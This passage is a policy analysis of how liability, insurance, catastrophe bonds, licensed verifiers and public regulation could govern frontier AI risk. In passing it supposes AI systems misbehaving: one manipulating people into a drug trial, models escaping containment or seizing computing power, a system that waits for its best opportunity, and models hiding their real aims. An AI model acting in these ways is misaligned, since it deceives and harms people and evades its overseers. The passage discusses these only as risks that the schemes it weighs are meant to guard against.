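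If a developer can't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe, its competitors could be required to pay the rest. Friedman calls this shared residual liability in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, and bases it on American state schemes in which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each competitor's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue.

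In the earlier worked example, a developer with $10 billion in assets caused a $50 billion accident. Under Friedman's plan, its competitors would pay the other $40 billion, so the victims would receive everything they were owed. But the developer could lose only $10 billion, so it still wouldn't pay $100 million a year to halve the chance of an accident.

Its competitors, however, would now together save $200 million a year if it did. They would gain even if they paid the full $100 million, so Friedman expects them to monitor one another and share safety tools. They might find this hard, because each would prefer the others to pay and none has an automatic right to inspect a rival. A mutual insurer could give them that right, and Friedman suggests that developers might set one up to protect themselves.

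A formula based on computing power and revenue would also create the wrong incentive, because a developer could lower its share by shrinking but not by improving its safeguards. The money might be less secure than it looks, because a disaster that bankrupted one developer would probably reduce the value of all the others.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already take on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and developers would pay them yearly interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Otherwise they would eventually get it back.

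AI Frontiers estimates that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want 10 to 14 per cent in interest. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could hold between $350 million and $500 million. Even $500 million is only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The proposal suggests the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion, which would still be small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Developers would also pay at least five times the expected loss, so few would probably buy much of this cover unless the law required it.

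To encourage safety, the interest rate would depend on an independent score of each developer's precautions. Suppose all five developers halved their risk and the score fully reflected this. The interest rate on a $500 million fund might then fall from 10 to 5 per cent, saving each developer $5 million a year. That might pay for an audit, but not for the $100 million precaution.

The bond also needs a trigger, an agreed event that releases the money. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of computing power, would be faster, but the bond might pay out after little harm or fail to pay out after a disaster. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments about who was responsible, but it weakens each developer's incentive to prevent accidents, because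 a rival's accident could trigger the payment.

Hurricanes rarely affect the stock market much, which is one reason investors like bonds that insure against them. An AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this might show the danger was greater than developers had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't trust the bonds' trigger.

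### Charging for near misses

A developer can't pay for a catastrophe after it happens, but it may be able to pay for the smaller accidents that come first. Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an accident shows that the developer was risking something much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Those harmed could recover their losses, and the developer would also pay for the risk that a similar system would deceive people on a far larger scale.

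Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the developer and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion per incident. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court can charge an extra $1 billion for each near miss, and the developer will face the full expected cost of the danger. If there are only ten, the court would have to charge $100 billion for each, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil accepts that the method fails when near misses are this rare, and that a system clever enough to wait for its best opportunity might give no warning. In that case, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as for new medicines.

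Near-miss damages could therefore improve a developer's incentives before a disaster, but they would not compensate its victims. They would also be hard to award under current American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. It has sometimes allowed judges to consider the harm that could have happened, but awarding $1 billion for a $1 million injury would be extreme.

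Some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurance for punitive damages. Developers there would have to pay these damages themselves, which is good for deterrence, but an insurer's only reason to prevent near misses would be the ordinary claims they cause. Punitive damages would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses when insurers and governments most need to learn about them.

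### Do ordinary precautions prevent catastrophes?

Weil's case for insuring only the losses that insurers can afford relies partly on the claim that precautions against those losses also make catastrophes less likely. Weil's example is the Hugging Face break-in, where the failures were weakened safeguards and poor containment. A more dangerous model could escape in the same way, so an insurer that had insisted on better containment might have reduced the risk of both insurable losses and catastrophes.

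This is probably the best reason to think that insurance could help with dangers larger than it can cover. But insurers would want only as much protection as ordinary claims justify. Suppose $20 million a year of security would stop most criminals from stealing a model, and another $300 million would stop a hostile government. If thefts by criminals cause nearly all the claims, the insurer will ask for the first $20 million of security and have little reason to ask for the rest. The break-in had fairly modest consequences. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help pay for better defences, but OpenAI had not agreed, according to CSIS.

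Some safety precautions prevent almost no ordinary insurance claims. For example, research on whether a model is hiding its real aims may do nothing to reduce lawsuits over copyright or false statements. If insurers make developers spend more on avoiding those lawsuits, they might spend less on this research.

Preventing small accidents could also remove warnings. A developer could train a model to stop the visible misbehaviour that leads to claims without fixing its cause. Weil's near-miss damages would then become less effective, because there would be fewer near misses for each catastrophe. If the developer fixed the cause instead, near misses and catastrophes would both become rarer. Claims would fall in either case, so an insurer could not tell from them which the developer had done.

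## Who would hold insurers to account, and could AI companies capture them?

Someone who oversees AI developers may recognise that a model is dangerous and approve it anyway, because the developer pays them. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the people who supervise it. In another form, the rules stay strict but mainly keep out smaller competitors. Frontier AI seems unusually vulnerable to both, because a few very rich developers employ many of the people who understand the technology well enough to check it.

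Insurers would face these pressures, but so would public agencies and independent verification organisations (IVOs), the licensed private certifiers that several recent laws and bills rely on.

### How licensed verifiers would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the best-known version of this idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They want governments to set the required outcomes and private regulators to compete to achieve them. For example, a government might want high confidence that no frontier model will help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. It would appoint experts to license companies that test for this, and every frontier developer would have to hire a licensed tester. A developer could switch to a faster or cheaper tester but, in theory, not to a more lenient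 one, because every tester would have to achieve the government's outcome or lose its licence.

Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over harm other people cause by misusing its models. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover the developer's own accidents, such as a model escaping during testing.

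Ball's version would remove much of the risk that a liability insurer might otherwise cover. If a criminal used a certified model to commit a $2 billion fraud, the victims couldn't sue the developer, so its insurer would owe nothing and have no reason to demand safeguards against fraud. Without the legal protection, an insurer could use a verifier's findings to set the developer's premium.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each developer would hire its own IVO, which would report to it and to a Commerce Department official at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to fix, and the IVO would have another week to judge whether those fixes were enough. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*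 (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill went to committee on 23 July.

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's proposal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that gave developers immunity for harm caused by certified models. Another version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators eventually dropped both protections. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September.

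The final law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), and it treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an IVO. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, will create a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bar anyone not on it from auditing AI systems for compliance with state law.

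Weil notes that Fathom backed SB 813. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international AI standards were still developing. We can infer little from OpenAI's support about whether the laws will work, because a developer might welcome verification if it expected to pass a rigorous test or if it expected to choose a lenient verifier.

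Connecticut will try the idea on a small scale under a 39-section AI law that the governor signed in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 5 in Five*). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to verify that companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a policy institute will then evaluate the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Weil says certification will help companies in court without shielding them completely. The pilot could provide good evidence about capture if the institute rechecks some of the verifiers' work instead of only asking participants whether they were satisfied.

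### The credit-rating problem

Weil compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that gave a low rating risked losing the next deal. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

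Hadfield and Clark use the same example as a warning, noting that the law shielded rating agencies from liability for their errors and that no government body formally supervised them. The FRONTIER Act would add government supervision but would also protect IVOs from liability. If a model caused a catastrophe, the IVO that had assessed it would be immune from lawsuits unless someone died or was seriously injured and the plaintiff could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The immunity is understandable, because few organisations would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main threat to a lenient IVO.

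Fathom thinks this threat will keep verifiers honest, but that depends on when officials discover the leniency. Suppose an IVO suspects a flaw that gives a new model a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. If it approves the model, it keeps a client worth $5 million a year in profit, and if it objects, the developer will go to a rival. Even if an accident were certain to cost the IVO a licence worth $200 million, its expected loss would be only $2 million a year, so it would still make more money by approving the model.

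Officials could change this by rechecking an IVO's work before anything went wrong, and the FRONTIER Act would let them order an extra assessment to test earlier findings. But Weil points out that a government that can recheck the work has less need for the verifiers. Hadfield and Clark reply that officials would have to supervise only five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. That would save a lot of effort with hiring software but little with frontier models, because so few companies develop them. Hadfield and Clark also warn that two or three developers may not provide enough business to support competing regulators.

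Ball's proposal would give developers a reason to avoid verifiers with a reputation for leniency. If the government revoked a verifier's licence, every developer the verifier had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. But officials might not dare to revoke the licence of a verifier that had certified half the industry. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained. American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, in 2005 instead of indicting it, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another firm.

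A better remedy may be to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For about half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

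This experiment supports Weil's complaint about auditors who depend on the companies they audit. It also weakens the case for replacing them with insurers, because governments could assign AI verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund. The main doubt is whether the method would work as well for AI, because nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe as directly as they can recheck a chimney's emissions.

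### What an insurer has at stake

An insurer in the IVO's position would have more to lose. If it had sold the developer a $1 billion policy, a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident would add $10 million a year to its expected claims. That is more than the $5 million the client is worth, so the insurer would demand a repair or a higher premium. But if the flaw added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the policy would cap the payout at $1 billion. The insurer's expected claims would then rise by only $1 million a year, so it would gain by keeping the client. Weil accepts that, for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

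Weil also discusses Underwriters Laboratories, which advocates of IVOs often cite as a successful private certifier. It earned its reputation while working for fire insurers, who paid when it made mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want an accurate label. This reasoning doesn't apply to frontier AI, since many of the people at risk never use it.

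However, the 2008 crisis is an awkward example for Weil because insurers failed in it too. Companies such as Ambac and MBIA guaranteed mortgage securities with their own capital, so they had good reason to examine those securities, but they still charged far too little. The business looked profitable for years, then the losses arrived together, and Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Underwriters at such a company can collect several years of bonuses before the first large claim, so they may have much less at stake than the company does.

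Competition for clients adds to the pressure on insurers to be lenient with developers. An insurer with five frontier developers as clients would lose a fifth of its business if it offended one and that developer left, while a car insurer with a million customers would hardly be affected by losing one. A developer also buys cover for its data centres, directors and computer systems, and could threaten to move all of that to another insurer.

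Developers could avoid independent judgment altogether by using captive insurers, which they would own. The mutual that Trout favours would be harder for one developer to control, but its members might still be lenient with one another because each would expect to need the same leniency later. Reinsurers could provide some independence because they wouldn't belong to the developers, and if they agreed to pay part of the mutual's losses, they would have reason to object to lenient decisions.

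The auditors that insurers use can also have conflicts of interest. An Anthropic co-founder invested in AIUC, though this doesn't prove that AIUC would favour Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry before receiving a licence. Under the bill, an insurer's auditor could still accept such an investment unless it also wanted to be an IVO.

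### Protecting the client instead of the public

An insurer that resists pressure from its clients may still do little for safety, because it can also save money by helping them win lawsuits. Cyber insurance shows how this can get in the way of preventing harm. A company that discovers a break-in often calls its insurer, which refers it to a lawyer from an approved list. The lawyer then hires the technicians who investigate, in the hope that legal privilege will keep their findings out of court.

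Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a report at all. Lawyers had become more cautious after a judge in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report. Without a report, a company's security staff may not learn how to stop the next attack.

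The same could happen with AI. Suppose investigators find that the hiring software rejected older applicants because of a fault in the underlying model. A written report would help other companies that rent the model, but it would also give the applicants strong evidence. An insurer facing one $10 million claim might prefer that nobody wrote it. An insurer with forty clients using the same model would have a stronger reason to want the report, since it could prevent claims against the other clients.

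Legislators can reduce this conflict. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of accidents as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although the underlying facts remain available. The board can therefore publish what it learns without deciding who pays. A similar rule for AI investigations would make frank reports less dangerous for developers and insurers, but it would force victims to find their own experts to explain what went wrong.

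Insurers can also save money by getting the law changed. They have supported caps on the damages courts can award, which reduce what insurers pay on claims without preventing injuries.

### Can AI companies capture public agencies?

Public agencies have no insurance to sell, but companies can influence them through lobbying, campaign money and professional friendships. Agencies also depend on industry for information. Hadfield and Clark discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Hadfield and Clark call the agency's oversight "grossly underfunded and inadequate" and note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported this before the crashes.

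An agency can be short of money even when politicians support its work. Ball gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties often backed the controls, but Congress didn't give the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and the bureau was still using outdated computer systems. An agency in that position has to trust much of what companies tell it, even if no one has tried to influence it.

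Industry funding could solve the money problem. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers and is funded by their fees. The plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. It was unclear who would pay for the new regulator. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body that week and wanted the industry to fund it so that it could afford skilled staff and computing power.

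Industry funding is less dangerous when companies can't choose their regulator. A broker that dislikes FINRA can't take its fees to a more lenient rival, whereas a developer under the FRONTIER Act could look for another IVO. Even when companies can't switch, funding can have subtler effects. Drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which in return accepts deadlines for reviewing new drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the agency disputed the analysis.

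The other form of capture, in which large companies use rules against smaller ones, came up again in late 2026. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture" for proposing federal rules on frontier developers. Anthropic might well gain if the rules also covered smaller rivals that couldn't afford to comply. But the FRONTIER Act would require only developers with billions of dollars in revenue to hire an IVO, so it would do little to stop a start-up from entering the market.

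Compulsory insurance could be a bigger obstacle. If a $2 billion policy cost 6 to 10 per cent of its limit, as Trout estimates for smaller policies, the yearly premium would be $120 million to $200 million. Alphabet could easily afford that, but a start-up might have to give up. That could be the right result if the start-up was just as dangerous as Alphabet and much less able to pay for an accident. Losing a competitor would still benefit Alphabet, so lawmakers would have reason to be suspicious if the largest developers asked for a high minimum level of cover.

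### Cooperation and antitrust

Supervision works better if developers share what they know about dangers with one another. Ball argues that they are unlikely to do this directly because they fear antitrust investigations. He thinks a neutral private body could pass information between them, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already does some of this. But companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to delay their products or to demand safeguards that only they can afford.

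Insurers have faced a similar accusation. In 1988 a group of states began suing insurers and reinsurers for conspiring to narrow American liability policies, in part by removing cover for pollution. The states said the companies had pressured ISO, which writes the standard forms, and threatened to boycott the broader version. Insurers' antitrust exemption doesn't cover boycotts, and in 1993 the Supreme Court let part of the case go ahead. The companies settled the following year, and ISO changed its board so that insurers no longer controlled it.

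ISO also wrote the generative AI exclusions of 2026. The old case shows how much power a small group can have over what businesses across the country can insure, though it is not evidence of a conspiracy over AI. A law that gave an AI mutual or its insurers a broad antitrust exemption would remove the means the states used to challenge that power.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

Even if an insurer is competent and nobody has captured it, one might still ask what entitles it to make the rules. Hadfield and Clark argue that leaving AI standards to industry creates a "democratic deficit", because many of the decisions are about values, and technical knowledge alone can't settle them. They mention an international standards document on bias in AI, which offers statistical measures of discrimination. They think judges, juries and public regulators should decide what counts as discrimination,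 because those people ultimately answer to the public.

The hiring software shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply for jobs, and 400 of the younger and 300 of the older ones meet the requirements. The software accepts half of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else. Qualified applicants are accepted at the same rate whatever their age, but the software accepts 20 per cent of all younger applicants and only 15 per cent of all older ones. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the job requirements are fair. An insurer would probably use whichever measure best predicted lawsuits, which makes sense for its business but doesn't settle what employers owe to older applicants.

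Catastrophic risk involves similar judgments. The FRONTIER Act would accept a model's remaining risk if the model's expected benefits were greater. A private verifier would make the first judgment, weighing, for example, new medicines against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, but public officials would license its methods and could order another assessment. An insurer setting a premium would leave out the medicines' value to patients and the cost of any deaths beyond the policy limit.

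Current public supervision of insurers would not fill this gap. State insurance commissioners check that insurers can pay their claims and, for many kinds of policy, that prices are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. They don't normally check whether a policy prevents accidents. Some states elect their commissioner, but even an elected commissioner could do the job well without insurers making anyone safer.

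The public also sees little of what insurers require, because a policy is a private contract and its conditions may reveal a developer's weaknesses. Weil points out that insurers already file their prices and policy forms with state regulators. But American businesses often buy cover for unusual risks from "surplus lines" insurers, including many at Lloyd's of London, and states exempt these insurers from most filing requirements. Frontier developers would probably buy much of their cover this way. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would make developers publish a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days, and officials could challenge redactions that hid too much.

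### When a refusal works as a ban

If the law or customers require insurance, insurers can shut a company down by refusing to cover it. The small Californian city of Maywood lost its police force this way in 2010. Its insurer, a pool owned by the cities it insured, cancelled Maywood's cover after many costly claims against the police and the city's failure to meet the pool's conditions. Maywood couldn't operate without insurance, so it disbanded the force and paid the county sheriff to take over.

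The force had a terrible record. The state's attorney general had already investigated it and demanded reforms, but the insurer achieved in months what public officials had not. Supporters of regulation by insurance could fairly count this as a success. But the people of Maywood never voted on whether to keep their police, and the pool's managers didn't answer to them.

Governments usually have to explain such decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give the facts and reasons in a written final order and state what would persuade the Secretary to lift it. A broker disciplined by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. An insurer can generally turn down a new customer without giving reasons or offering an appeal, as long as it doesn't break discrimination or antitrust law.

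Lawmakers could let developers appeal when an insurer refuses them cover, but they would have to decide what a developer gets if it wins. Ordering the insurer to reconsider might achieve little. Ordering it to provide cover would force it to risk its money on a developer it considered dangerous, which would undermine the argument that insurers make good judges because their own money is at stake.

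In the 1960s, American insurers refused to cover many buildings in poor city neighbourhoods, and without insurance the owners couldn't get mortgages. After riots later that decade, Congress encouraged states to set up Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, which cover property that ordinary insurers turn down. A similar plan for AI would protect a start-up from an unfair refusal. It would also let a reckless developer get insurance, unless the plan could refuse applicants for safety reasons, and then somebody would again have to judge how safe they were.

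### Victims and small companies

The developer and the insurer negotiate the policy's limit, exclusions and safeguards without the people the AI system might harm. After an accident, the insurer has a financial interest in paying victims less. In most American states, victims normally can't sue the insurer directly until they have won a judgment or settlement against the developer. An agency may also neglect victims, but American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments from anyone, including people who expect the rule to harm them.

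Victims could have a formal role under a private system too. A law could require an AI mutual to include public representatives on its board, with access to incident reports and the right to publish objections. Without technical help, these representatives would depend on developers to explain the reports. SB 813 offers a modest precedent by listing consumer, labour and civil society groups among those the state agency can consult about verifiers. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

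Insurers' conditions can be harder for small companies to meet. A $50,000 audit costs 5 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $1 million, and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $500 million. The larger company can also hire a broker to negotiate its conditions, while the smaller one usually has to accept standard terms. Public rules can be just as burdensome, but legislators often exempt small companies from them. An insurer has no reason to exempt a small company whose product is risky, and a person harmed by that product wouldn't want the company exempted.

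### Adding public control

Defenders of private oversight can answer many of these objections by leaving the most important decisions to elected officials. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, governments would choose the outcomes and leave only the methods to private regulators. Legislatures could control insurers similarly, by deciding which harms a policy must cover, how much coverage it must provide and which exclusions to forbid. They could also turn good private standards into law, as states did with the engineers' code for boilers, and add the disclosure duties that Weil proposes.

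Most of this seems workable, but legislators would have to make difficult choices that they might hope to leave to insurers. AI companies could also capture the legislators. A developer that couldn't persuade its insurer to accept weak safeguards might persuade a legislature to lower the minimum cover or cap the damages. A single change like that would weaken every insurer's incentives.

A more practical defence is that the alternative may be no rule at all. When Newsom signed SB 813, the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. An insurer's conditions may be better than nothing even if nobody voted for them. This defence is stronger for voluntary insurance than for compulsory insurance, which needs a legislature to act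 anyway. If legislators can agree to make developers buy insurance, they can put disclosure duties and a right of appeal in the same law.

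## Can insurance replace public regulation, or does it depend on it?

A liability insurer pays only what a court could make its policyholder pay. Insurers could therefore replace safety rules only where the threat of a lawsuit would already prevent much of the harm. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) proposes a test for when that is likely.

### Shavell's test

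The first factor in the test is who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its product better than officials do, liability lets it choose the best precautions, whereas a rule might require the wrong ones. The next two factors are whether the company could pay for the harm and whether anyone would sue it. A company that expects to escape payment for either reason has little to fear from liability, but it still has to obey a rule. The last factor is the cost of running each system. Lawsuits cost little until somebody gets hurt, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year.

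Shavell concluded that the law already broadly follows this pattern. It leaves ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly restricts many activities that endanger health or the environment. Some AI products pose risks like those of ordinary accidents, while others pose risks more like those the law restricts directly.

| Shavell's question | Customer-service chatbot | Frontier model that could enable a catastrophe |
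|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The business that uses it | Developers know more about the model, governments about weapons and attackers |
| Could the company pay? | Almost always | No |
| Would victims sue? | Some would, but many losses are too small | Often not, because the harm would be hard to trace |
| Which system is cheaper to run? | Liability | Regulation is affordable, because there are few developers |

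The Air Canada chatbot mentioned earlier had misstated the airline's discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline knew its own fare rules and could read the chat logs, so no official was better placed to find the mistake. If 10,000 businesses used such chatbots, inspecting each one every year at $5,000 per inspection would cost $50 million. If 100 customers sued, resolving their cases at $20,000 each would cost $2 million. Liability works less well when a customer loses $20 and doesn't sue, but a consumer-protection agency can deal with repeated complaints without licensing every chatbot.

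If a model helped someone start an epidemic that killed a million people, no developer could pay the damages. The victims' families would also have to show that the model made a difference to a criminal who may also have used textbooks and other models. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that developers might move to countries with weaker liability laws, and that courts elsewhere would struggle to collect damages from them. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, so liability would do little to restrain a state that took over a developer.

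Regulation looks affordable by comparison. An agency that spent $200 million a year supervising frontier developers would be worth its cost if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.02 percentage points. Liability has a clear advantage only on the question about knowledge, and even there a developer may not know which steps in making a weapon are hardest for terrorists, because governments keep much of that information secret.

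Hiring software falls between these cases. The company that sells it understands it better than an official would, but rejected applicants rarely learn why, and the company may not be able to pay them all. A fairly light rule could help with the first problem. New York City, for example, requires employers to tell applicants when they use such software and to publish the results of a yearly bias audit.

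Insurance helps with only some of the problems Shavell's questions raise. It increases what a company can pay, up to the policy limit, and an insurer that studies many companies may learn something each of them missed. But insurance doesn't help victims find out who harmed them, and it adds to the running costs. In the opening example, a third of the hiring company's premium covered the insurer's expenses and capital.

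### Is uncertainty a reason to prefer liability?

In comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) responded to the experts Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047. They argue that the case for liability is particularly strong for extreme risks, which is nearly the opposite of what Shavell's test suggests.

Their main reason is that nobody yet knows which precautions work best for frontier models, so a legislature would have to guess which ones to require. It would also need broad agreement that the danger justified the cost. Liability requires less agreement, because a developer that is sure its models are harmless should expect to pay nothing, while one that is worried has a reason to spend money on safety.

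But this works only while the developer can pay. A developer with $10 billion in assets would bear only 1 per cent of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. Weil would address this shortfall by making developers pay damages for near misses, but accepts that this fails when a disaster comes without warning.

Weil and Arnold also reject a tax on AI risk because they think nobody can measure the risk in advance. But an insurer has to estimate that risk in advance to set a premium. This is somewhat easier than setting a tax, because the insurer needs to estimate only the losses it would cover and can adjust its prices as claims come in. Neither advantage helps much with a one-time disaster that costs far more than the policy limit.

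*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators don't know how dangerous each company is, and that some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay. Under these conditions, neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right precautions, and using them together is generally better.

For example, a $30 million set of tests might be worthwhile at every frontier developer, while another $100 million of containment is worthwhile only for the most dangerous models. A regulator that can't tell which models those are can require the tests from everyone. Liability then gives the riskiest developers a reason to add the containment, as long as they expect to be sued and can pay the damages. The rule can be less strict than it would need to be without liability, because it only has to set a minimum.

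### What insurers need from the state

Insurers first need the law to establish who owes damages. The draft Weil and Arnold criticised suggested that encouraging insurance might by itself lead companies to give public safety more weight. They replied that companies have no reason to buy cover if they don't expect to be liable. Making them buy it wouldn't solve the problem, because premiums would stop tracking the harm. This could happen if the law had gaps or nobody enforced it, if legislators protected certified developers from lawsuits, or if federal law overrode state law.

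The earlier example, in which a $100 million precaution halves the risk of a $50 billion accident, shows how an insurance mandate could fail. Suppose the law requires full cover, the insurer prices it perfectly, and courts would hold the developer liable for only one in five such accidents. The premium is then $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, whereas it would be $500 million and $250 million if courts always held the developer liable. The developer won't spend $100 million on a precaution that saves it only $50 million in premiums, even though the precaution would cut society's expected losses by $250 million.

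Insurers also need records of what goes wrong. Suppose a safeguard cuts a company's yearly chance of a claim from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. An insurer with 100 customers that use the safeguard and 100 that don't should expect one claim a year from the users and two from the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With records from 10,000 companies of each kind, it would see about 100 claims against 200 and could easily detect the difference, provided the records listed each company's safeguards.

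California's incident reports will help insurers less than they could. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Insurers will struggle to learn which developer reported an incident unless they ask developers themselves.

Stricter liability could also make these records worse, because companies often hide incidents for fear of lawsuits. The largest fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a developer facing a $1 billion lawsuit might hide the incident and risk the fine. Legislators who want both liability and honest reports would probably need to set much larger penalties for hiding an incident.

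If insurance isn't compulsory, developers that can't pay for a disaster, or don't expect one, may stay uninsured. If it is compulsory, someone has to enforce the requirement. Almost every American state requires drivers to have insurance, but about one in seven drivers has none. Checking a few frontier developers would be much easier, though the penalty for being uninsured would have to be large enough to matter to them.

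A mandate can also backfire if insurers can't see how careful their customers are, as with the flat premium in the same example. Economic theory suggests that banning liability insurance could then work better than requiring it.

Finally, the state has to make sure that insurers can pay, because an insurer can be judgment-proof too. An insurer that has $500 million and sells a $2 billion policy can set its price as though it will never pay more than $500 million, and so undercut any insurer that intends to pay in full. Trout expects some such underpricing if the law accepts coverage from any insurer, but doubts that the effect would be large, because weak insurers may avoid such a new market while they try to improve their credit ratings.

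HIH, one of Australia's largest insurers, collapsed in 2001 with a shortfall of up to 5.3 billion Australian dollars. It had charged too little for years and set aside too little for claims. Many builders could not legally work without the kind of cover it sold, so its collapse held up construction. State governments paid many homeowners' claims.

American states run guaranty funds that pay some of a failed insurer's claims, but usually no more than a few hundred thousand dollars per claim. The funds also generally exclude surplus lines insurers, from which frontier developers would probably buy much of their coverage. These limits strengthen the case for Trout's proposal to accept only insurers with a high financial rating.

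Insurers could supply some of this themselves, for example by pooling their claims records. But they can't create a liability rule or force a reluctant developer to buy cover.

### Should reporting come before liability?

Schwarcz and Wolff would start with reporting, and they defend California's decision to drop SB 1047's emphasis on liability and pass a transparency law instead. If insurers can't judge AI risks or identify good safeguards, more liability may mainly lead them to hire lawyers and require symbolic precautions. A transparency law would produce reports that both insurers and governments could learn from. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may be frequent enough for insurers to model well.

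Weil and Arnold reply that transparency alone has failed before. Climate science has been reasonably clear for decades, but fossil fuel companies kept polluting because they didn't have to pay for the damage. Weil and Arnold see liability as the nearest equivalent to a carbon price for AI. The comparison is imperfect because a carbon price applies to every tonne as a company emits it, while liability for a catastrophe might never be collected. But they are probably right that a developer can publish an alarming risk assessment and then carry on as before.

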